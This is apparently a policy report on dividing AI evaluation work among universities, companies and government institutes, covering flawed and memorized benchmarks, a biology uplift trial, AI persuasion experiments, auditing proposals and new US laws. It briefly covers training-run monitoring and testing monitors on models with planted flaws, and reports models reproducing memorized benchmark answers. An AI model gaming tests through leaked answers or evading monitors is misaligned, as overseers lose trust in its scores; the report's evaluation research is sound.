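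That is 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full 500. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because the 138 were not a random sample. OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing, and a faulty test is one of the main reasons that might happen. If the engineers judged correctly, the 16.4% is closer to a minimum, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems. It was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, since a wrong fix that passes them counts as a success.

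In 49 of the 82 cases, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. For example, one test looked for a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used a different one would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for things that nobody had asked for. One of these came from a fix for three separate faults, but the description mentioned only one. The last seven had other problems.

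Flaws like these are easy to miss while models are weak. A model that solves 30% of the problems fails 350, and the 82 flawed problems make up at most 23% of those failures. A model that solves 80.9% fails about 95, and the flawed problems could make up as much as 86% of those.

Models can still solve the flawed problems, though, if they have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning included a detail from a later software release that the tests required but the problem description did not mention. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to probe three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorized information about each problem. All three could reproduce details of some problems or their fixes. Given only a problem's ID, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both the description and the exact change to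 the code.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. It had a stake in this because its rivals used the benchmark too, but it was also criticising its own selection of problems.

Universities had the access they needed to do this audit first, since the problems were public and academics had 18 months to examine them. But the audit took 828 reviews by experienced engineers (six for each of 138 problems), and the reward would have been a paper correcting someone else's answer key. OpenAI did have one clear advantage in studying leaked answers, because it could read GPT-5.2's private reasoning.

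A company's audit isn't final either. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI later found serious faults in about 30% of the new benchmark's 731 public tasks. That figure covers the whole public set, while OpenAI audited only the hard cases in the old benchmark, so it does not show that the new one is worse.

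### The FrontierMath corrections

The FrontierMath problems were private, so outsiders had less chance of finding their errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says the organization believed most of the flags were correct and would complete a human review before publishing new scores.

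Epoch AI released the corrected version of FrontierMath on 12 June. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones in its change log, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, the hardest group, Epoch corrected or removed 19 of 50. The overall share was higher than first estimated, so the early review may have missed some errors, or Epoch may also have corrected non-fatal ones.

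Experts had vetted these problems, but the high error rate is less surprising given how hard they are. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) says that a typical problem would take a researcher in the right field several hours, so a reviewer may need hours to discover that an answer is wrong. AI models can now do some of this work. If several strong models independently agree on an answer that differs from the key, a person should probably check the key.

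How much the errors matter depends on what people used the published results for. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by a commercial firm, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly the same. The old results would still have been useful for choosing the best model, but they understated what the models could do.

Anyone can look up a disputed SWE-bench problem and decide whether OpenAI was right. For FrontierMath, outsiders mostly have to trust that Epoch dealt properly with the 147 faulty problems, although its willingness to make an embarrassing announcement is some reason to trust it.

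### Who finds which errors

Academics have been good at finding faults in what a benchmark claims to measure, how its authors chose the questions and how they compared the scores. This takes expertise and a lot of reading, and a company has little commercial reason to review hundreds of other people's benchmarks. Organisations that repeatedly run strong models are better placed to find faulty answer keys, because the questions those models still get wrong show them where to look. Developers have the best evidence of leaked answers, though outsiders can still look for leaks by questioning a model or writing new problems. Competitors can most easily notice unfair treatment on a leaderboard, but they have a reason to exaggerate it, so academics are useful as co-authors or as a second team.

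Universities could therefore lead much of the work on methods, but they would need more material from whoever runs the tests, starting with the test items and answer keys. If an evaluator has to keep these private, it could let a few outside specialists inspect a random sample, which would give a better estimate of the error rate than an audit of failures. It could also publish the problems it has removed, such as the 12 from FrontierMath, which would show what kinds of mistakes expert reviewers had missed.

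Academics also need transcripts of every attempt, including the successful ones. A transcript can sometimes show whether a model worked out how to fix the software or remembered the fix, which a score can't show. For a leaderboard based on votes, they need the record of each contest and the scores of every version tested, including versions the developer never released.

Finally, they need the run settings: the exact model version, the prompts and tools, the compute limits, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. OpenAI chose its 138 problems because o3 had not solved them "consistently". Another team can't repeat that selection without knowing how many of the 64 runs had to fail for a problem to be included.

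## Who is best placed to study effects on people and expert work?

Universities seem to have an advantage when a test needs volunteers, ethical approval or deep knowledge of a subject. Psychologists and medical researchers have long run controlled experiments on people, and universities have committees to review such studies. But the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory had no university author, and a major set of experiments on AI persuasion relied on a government institute's money and engineers.

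### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI models beat experts on some written tests of biology, but much laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week uplift study in the summer of 2025 that tested whether the models help beginners with such work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

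Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their five tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used materials that could not be combined into anything dangerous. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus.

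Four of the 77 AI users (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 others (6.6%). The trial found no statistically significant difference, but this null result doesn't show that AI made no difference. Only nine people succeeded, and if two more AI users had finished, the AI group would have been ahead. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

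Because so few people finished, the team also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI users were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This means AI could have cut the success rate by about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times as high. The interval is wide because few people completed the harder tasks and because the model allows for differences between tasks and between people. The team chose this analysis after the trial, so the estimate is weaker evidence than one from an analysis planned in advance.

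There were other signs that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also got further through the tasks, with a larger share reaching 21 of the 22 steps that the team tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and 40% of the AI users never uploaded an image, so better models or better-trained users might have done more.

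This limits what we can conclude from the trial now. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end. By the time the paper came out in February 2026, Anthropic and Google had already released stronger models, and people have also had more practice with chatbots since then. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst a frontier model could do. It is a useful baseline for mid-2025, but not a reason to feel reassured about GPT-6 Astra.

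The trial did not need a university. Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, ran it with a METR researcher and an independent co-author. Advarra, a commercial company that reviews research on people, gave ethical approval. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, and two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation, paid for it. Universities' main contribution was a supply of nearby students, though staff at Johns Hopkins University also helped with the study's design or operations.

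The study probably needed the companies' cooperation, because the models ran without their usual safety filters. Staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also helped with the design or operations. An advisory board considered the risks of publication and authorised it, and two of its ten members represented funders, including the Frontier Model Forum. The funders had no authority over the design, but a university team would probably have been uneasy about giving an industry body a seat on the board that decided whether its results could be published.

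### Persuasion experiments at Oxford and AISI

University and government researchers worked together on *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments in which AI models and people tried to persuade 6,923 online participants. They publicly registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards.

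In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position before and after a text conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Software randomly assigned each participant to discuss the policy with an AI persuader or a human persuader, or to have a control conversation with an AI about a non-political topic. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved people's views on a 100-point scale, compared with the control conversation.

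| Persuader | Number of people | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI models | – | About 13–14 |

The participants had good reasons to try hard. The best in most groups could win up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the topics and were paid to research them. The debaters were also coached by practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. The coaching may have helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

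The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and came almost instantly, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

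In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The AI raised about 21p more per person than the control, and professional canvassers raised about 7p more. The paper's claim that AI was more than three times as effective is based on the ratio of these figures, which is very uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The gap of about 15p between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain.

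Most of the effect did not last. The team contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The experiments involved only text conversations between strangers, and the participants were paid volunteers. Canvassers might be more persuasive face to face, and people scrolling through social media might not spend 14 minutes talking to an AI.

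AISI paid for the research, and one of its staff led the work on the chat platform. Three of the eight authors had posts at both Oxford and AISI, two worked only for AISI, and the others were at Oxford, Stanford and the London School of Economics. The academics brought experience of designing persuasion experiments, and the AI's instructions drew on earlier research by members of the team. The models were commercial products, so a university with enough money could have run these experiments. In the first experiment alone, the debaters' preparation time and conversation bonuses cost about £22,000, not counting prizes or their hourly pay for the conversations.

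Working with the government made the results less open. The team published its code and enough data to reproduce the statistics, but an AISI policy forbids sharing transcripts with third parties. Apart from 24 examples, outsiders can't read the conversations or check whether the software counted factual claims correctly. The restriction is reasonable, since the transcripts often contain personal data and someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. But academics who work with a government institute may have to accept limits on sharing data they wouldn't face working independently.

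### When researchers mark an AI's work

It can be hard to find someone able to grade original research. A conference reviewer may have only a few hours and know little about the exact question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) therefore gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and had the papers' authors review the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agents could not look up the answers, and the reviewers had already spent months on the same problems.

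One question was whether researchers could control an AI model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model for analysing tables has become less accurate on new data. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors for its experiments.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring the one on personality 2 out of 6 and the one on the alarm 1 out of 6. The agents did almost all the engineering themselves, from running hundreds of experiments to repairing crashed machines, but they showed poor research judgement. In the alarm project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents gave up on their most ambitious ideas within about ten hours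 and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

The expert reviewers noticed that the agents' early ideas resembled the experts' own first attempts, which an ordinary reviewer would not have known. This suggests that the agents failed mainly because they handled setbacks badly, rather than because they started with bad ideas. The agents' AI reviewers also raised many of the same criticisms as the experts. AI might therefore take over some of the reviewing, but both papers were bad, so the test could not show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

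Two papers are a very small sample, and the human reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work. The reviewers may also have preferred their own solutions. Stephan Rabanser, a member of the core team that ran the evaluation, was an author of one of the original papers. The paper discloses that some core team members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews but could not release the full record of the alarm project because the original paper was still unpublished.

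The evaluation also had no human comparison. A skilled researcher given the same six days might have failed too, although the agents' unspent budgets suggest that time and money weren't their main problem. GPT-5.6 Sol made many of the same mistakes in a further run on the alarm question. The team could not properly test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The results are compatible with Anthropic's claim that Claude "leads" a quarter of its AI research and development, since Claude could do most of the work on many tasks while people choose the questions and judge the answers.

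Princeton led the work, with funding from Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences and free OpenAI credits for the GPT-5.6 run. Only one of the two sets of reviewers came from a university. Nguyen is at the University of Toronto, while the reviewers of the personality paper worked at UK AISI. An AI company could run the same kind of test on its own unpublished research, as OpenAI does with bugs from its past experiments. But universities have unpublished work in many more subjects, so they would be especially useful for extending the method beyond AI research.

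### Who reports on social effects?

Reuel and colleagues studied how thoroughly developers and outsiders report on the social effects of AI models. They read 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored each one from 0 to 3 on seven topics. A 0 meant the topic was absent, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant a result with little explanation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the evaluation. They adjusted the rules for environmental impact and financial costs, which aren't usually measured with a benchmark.

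Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside evaluations scored 2.64. The table shows how coverage differed by topic. Its last column measures activity rather than the number of separate studies, because an outside study that tested several models can count several times.

| Topic | Developers' release reports that covered it (of 186) | Outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 (33%) | 465 |
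| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Conditions for data workers and content moderators | 15 (8%) | 0 |

Outsiders did the most work on topics they could study by sending prompts to a model, and much less on topics that required a developer's private records. For Anthropic's models, for example, the researchers recorded 101 outside evaluations of sensitive content and none of environmental impact. An outsider can't work out how much electricity training used without knowing what computing the company ran, and can't judge moderators' working conditions without finding out who the moderators are.

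Developers have reported less about the environment since 2023. An employee of a for-profit developer said in an interview that it had become "a touchy subject" and that companies did not want to look bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help the business or regulation requires them. These explanations are plausible, but they come from a group of only ten interviews.

The difference between 0.77 and 2.64 exaggerates how much better outsiders are. The team searched for outside studies by topic, so it usually left out outsiders who had not studied a topic, but it gave developers a zero when they reported nothing. The scores also measure how much detail a report gave, so a badly designed test can earn a 3 if the report describes it well. Some of the outsiders were not academics. The later sources included public leaderboards as well as research papers, so the results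 support outside evaluation in general more than university evaluation.

The reports were public, so the project did not need a university's equipment or special access. The Weizenbaum Institute, a research institute in Berlin, approved the interviews. The scorers had to read a lot and agree with one another. The analysis left out effects that depend on how people use a model, such as changes in trust or inequality.

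### What ethics review can and can't do

Universities already have ethics committees, so researchers don't have to set one up for each study. A committee considers whether participants understand what they are agreeing to and can leave without a penalty. It can also decide whether withholding information is acceptable, as when participants in the persuasion experiments did not know whether they were talking to an AI. An AI company that tries two versions of its chatbot on its customers may not need such a committee's approval.

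But other organisations can also get ethical review. Active Site used a commercial board, and Oxford and an internal board at AISI both approved the persuasion experiments. A university committee may be more independent than a board that earns fees from the organisations it reviews, though universities also want their researchers to win grants.

An approved study may still be unable to answer its question. The novice trial had ethical approval and a detailed plan, but far fewer people completed the tasks than its designers expected.

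### Real use, speed and expertise

The persuasion experiments show what an AI can do in a paid 14-minute conversation, but not how often people have such conversations in ordinary life or whether repeated ones have a larger effect. Companies' usage records could help show how common these conversations are. Chat histories from volunteers are a weaker substitute, because people who have used a chatbot for something embarrassing or illegal are less likely to share them.

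Trials with people are also slow. The novice trial took eight weeks, longer than a model usually stays in the lead, and the paper appeared almost six months after the last session. Adding new models during a trial keeps it more up to date, but then participants don't all get the same help. When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, some of the AI users had already finished growing their cells. Repeating the trial with newer models would require new volunteers and another eight weeks in a laboratory.

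Universities don't have all the relevant experts either. AISI employed the reviewers of one of the agents' papers, and much of the knowledge about weapons is classified. Academics may also know how to design a fair test of a job without being the best people to do it. In the donation experiment, the researchers designed the comparison but needed professional canvassers to make it a serious test. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

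## How should evaluation work be divided?

The persuasion experiments combined Oxford's experience of designing trials with AISI's money and engineers. Other organisations could divide an evaluation in the same way, but they would need a rule for deciding who does what. Two research teams have each proposed one. Merlin Stein, Robert Trager and Amin Oueslati worked on both proposals, so agreement between the two adds little support to either.

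### Lessons from aircraft, accounts and nuclear plants

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine existing auditing regimes, nearly all of them American, to see when governments do the checking themselves. The regimes cover civil aircraft, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, medical software, online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power systems and government contractors.

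Stein and colleagues divided an audit into three stages: developing the test, collecting the evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies do much of the work at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where the information was sensitive, checking was expensive, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm, a combination the researchers call "criticality". Public bodies also did more in markets dominated by a few large companies, where the number of audits was probably manageable.

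Their rule for assigning an audit has three steps. A government first asks how critical the audit is. If it is critical, the auditor should be a public body or someone a public body appoints. The government then asks who has, or could develop, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently, and how many audits there will be. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For advanced AI, they therefore recommended that public bodies take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks, need grey-box or white-box access and reveal sensitive information. A private market under public supervision could handle most black-box tests, along with audits of a company's governance and security. Large jurisdictions such as the United States might need hundreds of public staff for this. A 2025 revision, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations*, kept these recommendations.

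The case studies show who does the auditing, but Stein and colleagues did not measure whether the audits work. They assumed that a regime works well when the auditor's strengths match the industry's conditions, and nine cases are too few to test that. Some of their measures were also crude. For example, they used the number of Google News results to represent public concern.

The AI market has also changed since 2024. The team thought public bodies could cope partly because so few companies could afford to train the best models. But leading developers now release a new model about every two months on average, according to Uma Kalkar and colleagues in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*. A public institute would need a lot more staff to white-box test every release, or else a way to choose which models to test.

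Universities have no category of their own in this scheme. Stein and colleagues count academics among the more independent auditors, and suggest in a footnote that they could come under "publicly-appointed auditors". A professor whom AISI appointed to help with a white-box test would fit, if she could get security clearance. Stein and colleagues also advise evaluators to specialise in one or two areas and to develop tests on open models before transferring them to closed ones, which suits academics well.

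### First who can, then who should

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, addresses the narrower question of who should create a test. A government institute could write the test itself, write it jointly with experts it hires, pay outsiders to write it, or leave it to the AI companies. To choose, the institute first identifies which organisations can do the job, then picks the most suitable one.

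The memo announces nine criteria but numbers only eight, four about the risk and four about the method.

| Criterion | What the institute needs to know |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | Who understands the subject, such as virology or misinformation? |
| Sensitive information | Does writing the test require classified material? |
| Urgency | Could harm come soon, before an adequate test exists? |
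| Incentives | Does the developer of the test want to prevent the harm as much as the public does? |
| Model access | Does the test have to fit one particular model, or will it work on any? |
| Cost | Who can pay for the data, experts and computing? |
| Knowledge of the method | Who can prompt a model well or examine its internal workings? |
| Verifiability | Could a government tell if the test did not work? |

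The memo's worked cases also use two considerations not on the list: how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the testing methods are. One of these may be the missing criterion.

At the second step, the institute asks which capable organisation would be quickest and whether that organisation is independent enough, given how serious the harm would be. An organisation with a conflict of interest may still be acceptable if a public body could detect a bad test.

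Thurnherr and colleagues apply this to three cases. The first is a test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons, using something close to white-box access. They assign it to government institutes because it needs extensive access to the model and may require classified information. The second is an uplift study of whether a model helps people make biological weapons by explaining unclassified information. The harm could be just as great, but the material is not secret, so they say governments should fund several outside groups to design such studies. Governments might also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify. They reach the same answer for the third case, black-box tests of misuse in hacking, because many people outside government understand cybersecurity.

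Later experience makes two of these answers look optimistic. In the memo, Thurnherr and colleagues assume that an uplift study would be fairly cheap to develop and would not need extensive model access. But the Massachusetts trial with novices occupied a laboratory for eight weeks and used models without their usual safety filters. The difference is partly because the memo covers only the design of a study, though a design is of little use if nobody can run the trial. In cybersecurity, outside groups can write small tasks, but AISI needed five months and help from an intelligence agency to develop Zero Energy.

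The memo's co-authors include staff of SecureBio and Apollo Research, which could receive some of the funding the memo recommends, and staff of AISI, which could gain influence. The memo says that not all of its authors agree with every point.

### Four more cases

Thurnherr and colleagues did not consider the next four cases. The answers are this report's own, and apply the memo's two steps to running a test as well as writing one.

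Suppose someone wants to know whether a public benchmark of medical questions measures the ability to give safe advice. Ordinary API access is enough, and the work mostly needs doctors and people who understand test design. A university with a medical school, a developer or a well-funded non-profit could do this. The developer might be quicker, but it may be using its score to sell a health product, so the university is more suitable, provided it did not write the benchmark. Readers could catch a careless audit by comparing its criticisms with the questions.

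The university would still need engineers, perhaps from a developer or an independent evaluator. In 2024 a Stanford team scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria. Most were strongest in design and weakest in implementation, according to Stanford HAI.

A trial of whether a new model helps novices in a biology laboratory needs a laboratory, volunteers, ethical approval and harmless tasks. It also needs a version of the model without its filters, which the developer has to supply. A university or a specialist non-profit can arrange the rest if somebody pays. The developer could pay a contractor to run the trial, but it would then be paying for evidence about its own product.

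A team that starts from nothing may not finish the trial before the model is out of date, so the best choice is probably a permanent trial team at a university or non-profit that already has a laboratory and an approved procedure. A government institute could pay for the trial and advise on which details are too dangerous to publish, so that an industry body would not have to do either.

The hardest thing to find for a safety test in Kiswahili is fluent speakers who know what a convincing local scam looks like. The test needs only ordinary model access and costs little compared with a laboratory trial. A Kenyan university could do this work and has no stake in the result. But a foreign institute with no Kiswahili speakers could not verify the quality of the test, so a second group of speakers should independently mark a sample of the answers. The foreign institute could supply computing and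 run the test on unreleased models, but the Kenyan team should control the scoring because automatic graders have been unreliable in Kiswahili.

Monitoring the training run of a frontier model requires checkpoints, records of what the company rewarded, and staff who can respond at any hour. Only the developer and any embedded evaluators it admits have these, so a university could not do the monitoring. The developer can respond fastest and is the only one able to stop the run, but it has strong commercial reasons to let the run continue. A government outside the company could not easily tell whether the monitoring was weak. The developer should therefore operate the monitoring, while an embedded evaluator leads the assessment of whether it works. Academics can help by testing monitoring methods on small models in which they have planted flaws.

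| Task | Lead actor | Supporting actor | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of a public benchmark's validity | University group that did not write it | Developers and independent evaluators, who supply transcripts and engineers | Needs subject knowledge and independence but little access |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Permanent trial team at a university or non-profit | Government institute for money and security advice; developer for the unfiltered model | Needs volunteers, ethical review and a laboratory that is ready to use |
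| Safety test in a little-studied language | Local university or research community | Government institute for computing and early access; second group of speakers | Outsiders cannot judge the answers |
| Assessment of training-run monitoring | Embedded evaluator | Developer, which runs the monitor; universities, which test methods | Needs deep access and independence from the developer |

Some of these answers depend on how much weight each criterion gets, which the method does not specify. If a company had to decide about a release next week and the benchmark looked faulty, urgency might outweigh independence, in which case the company's own engineers should check the benchmark first. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that their framework is not detailed enough to settle every case.

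### Auditing the whole company

A rival approach is to appoint an auditor for the whole company instead of assigning tests one at a time. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines such an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to private information. For-profit and non-profit auditors would also judge the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Their audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

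The best argument for this is that a company can be unsafe even when its model looks safe. A model may pass every test even though thieves could copy its weights or nobody reads the alerts from its monitor. If the work were divided by test, such problems might be nobody's job. Publishing more information would not be enough, because some details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. Companies already show comparable secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. Private auditors might also hire and adapt faster than a government could.

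The auditors could set their own measures rather than only check the tests a company chose. Their conclusions would lapse once the assumptions behind them no longer held. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as happens with the accountants who audit American public companies.

A university seems unlikely to run one of these audits, because an auditor would need to review a company's computing, security and management as well as its models, and to keep monitoring them as they changed. But the proposal allows auditors to form consortia or subcontract where they lack expertise, so an accounting firm could hire a university group to examine the biology tests. The proposal also calls for funding to study the quality of audits and to develop the methods that the two highest levels of assurance would need. Academics could do both without joining an audit.

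The proposal's many authors include academics from Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford and staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. Those non-profits might do the audits, so they have a stake in the proposal, but they also know better than most people what current access leaves out.

### Checking AI where people use it

Kalkar and colleagues think proposals for outside evaluation concentrate too much on frontier developers and catastrophes. Their paper is about independent verification organisations, licensed expert bodies that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. They want these organisations to also evaluate AI where people use it.

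Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, a finding would apply to a particular version, purpose and group of users. A good result for a tutoring program in one school system would not automatically cover a different population of pupils. This is persuasive because the same model can be harmless in one job and risky in another. An employer might use it to draft emails and to screen job applicants, but only the screening may need an outside check.

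An evaluator of such a system needs information from both the developer, who knows how the model was built, and the school or employer, which knows how people use it and what goes wrong. The organisation that uses a system often can't get the developer's information. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company for data about its algorithm. When the state's auditor asked for data, the agency didn't provide credible and complete data on time, which impeded later audits. Kalkar and colleagues propose requiring developers to share what the evaluator needs and letting an arbitrator settle disputes.

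Companies would no longer choose their evaluators. They would pay into a compulsory fund, and an independent administrator would assign and pay the evaluators. An evaluator would submit its plan before starting and be paid for each agreed stage it completed, whatever it found. If a company withheld necessary evidence, the evaluator could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so the company could not pass by withholding it.

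Universities fit this design better than they fit company-wide audits. Their teachers, doctors and social scientists know the settings where people use AI. The state could license a group for one kind of work, such as AI in classrooms, without expecting it to test hacking. Kalkar and colleagues also name academic laboratories among the "validation institutions" that would check whether evaluation methods work. The fund would include open grants for this validation work and for training. However, a university that validated a method and also sold evaluations using it would have a reason to overlook the method's faults, so it might have to choose between the two roles.

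The design's main weakness is that it needs a licensing body, a fund administrator, validation institutions and certifiers of individual evaluators, and most of these either do not exist or have no authority to do this work. Two of the four authors organise a testing programme at Virginia State University that does the kind of evaluation they recommend. This is another case of evaluators recommending more of their own work, though it does not undermine the argument.

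### The risk of false assurance

Some people object that evaluation can make the public less safe. A company can advertise a good result even though it does not prove that the model is harmless, and customers and politicians may then worry less than they should. Voluntary testing also leaves outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas a drug company has to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. If nobody has to act on a bad result, testing may improve the company's reputation more than it improves safety.

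Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages received top ratings, and investors trusted those ratings. Kalkar and colleagues fear the same result if AI companies choose and pay their evaluators.

The way a law uses test results could make this worse. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress. Under the bill, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of catastrophe, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A weak test that found nothing would protect the company from intervention.

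But if outsiders refused to test models, companies would still release them, and the public would have only the companies' own results. Outside tests can also correct a company's own, as AISI's did for GPT-6 Astra. Voluntary testing may make regulation easier, because legislators are reluctant to require a test that nobody knows how to perform. California and Illinois have now passed laws that rely on outside evaluators, which fits this argument, though the states might have passed them without it.

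Evaluators can also reduce false assurance by stating what they did not test. The assurance levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* and the "too little evidence" finding in Kalkar and colleagues' proposal both serve this purpose. Legal liability might encourage caution too. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, reported one commenter's view that AI audits should stay close to yes-or-no questions if auditors could be liable for false assurance, as financial auditors are. Such questions would make an auditor's legal duties clearer, but a plain yes would leave out the uncertainty that readers need to know about.

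The objection is strong against voluntary tests that lead to no action, and much weaker against tests whose results a regulator must consider. Universities could test the prediction that follows from it by showing people the same evaluation report with and without its limitations and measuring how much each version changed their trust in the system. Over several years, they could also compare incident rates in systems that had passed an audit with those in similar, unaudited systems. Academics who do not sell audits would have less to lose than auditors would if the audits turned out to be useless.

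### What the law now says

American lawmakers have mostly chosen outside evaluators over government testing, although the details differ a lot.

| Measure | Status | Role of outside evaluators | Could a university group qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law, September 2026 | The state can designate them, but no company has to use them | Yes, the law names academic institutions |
| California AB 1405 | Law, September 2026 | They must register before doing certain audits from 2029 | Probably |
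| Illinois SB 315 | Law, July 2026 | They audit large frontier developers every year from 2028 | Possibly, if it is competent and financially independent of the developers |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill in Congress, July 2026 | They would assess large frontier developers every six months | Depends on the licensing rules |
| White House accord | Voluntary, September 2026 | Companies pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator | Yes, if a company chooses it |

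SB 813 gives universities the clearest route to becoming designated auditors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an "AI auditor" can be a person, partnership, academic institution, non-profit or corporation that audits on behalf of a third party. California's Government Operations Agency can designate such an auditor as an independent verification organisation. The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from control by the company they assess. They may accept market-rate payment from the company, but it can't depend on the result.

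Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary and says the law takes effect on 1 January. Universities will have to wait longer to apply, because the agency has until January 2028 to publish its requirements. The statute applies that deadline to the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues describe it as the deadline for evaluators to get their designation. The agency's working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency may consult academic institutions, among others, but they have no guaranteed seat.

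The law gives companies one modest reason to pay for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to an approved standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

AB 1405 will matter more to groups that want to audit regularly. From January 2029, nobody can offer, sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in California without registering and paying a fee, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses the same term for audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 defines the term the same way, a professor who publishes a paper about a benchmark probably won't have to register, but one who checks a company's legal compliance for a client will.

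Registered auditors can't seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version of the bill would have kept them from taking a job there for a year afterwards. The final rule is much weaker, especially for doctoral students, who could finish an audit and apply to the company the next day. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a waiting period both for auditors who want to join a company they have audited and for former employees who want to audit it.

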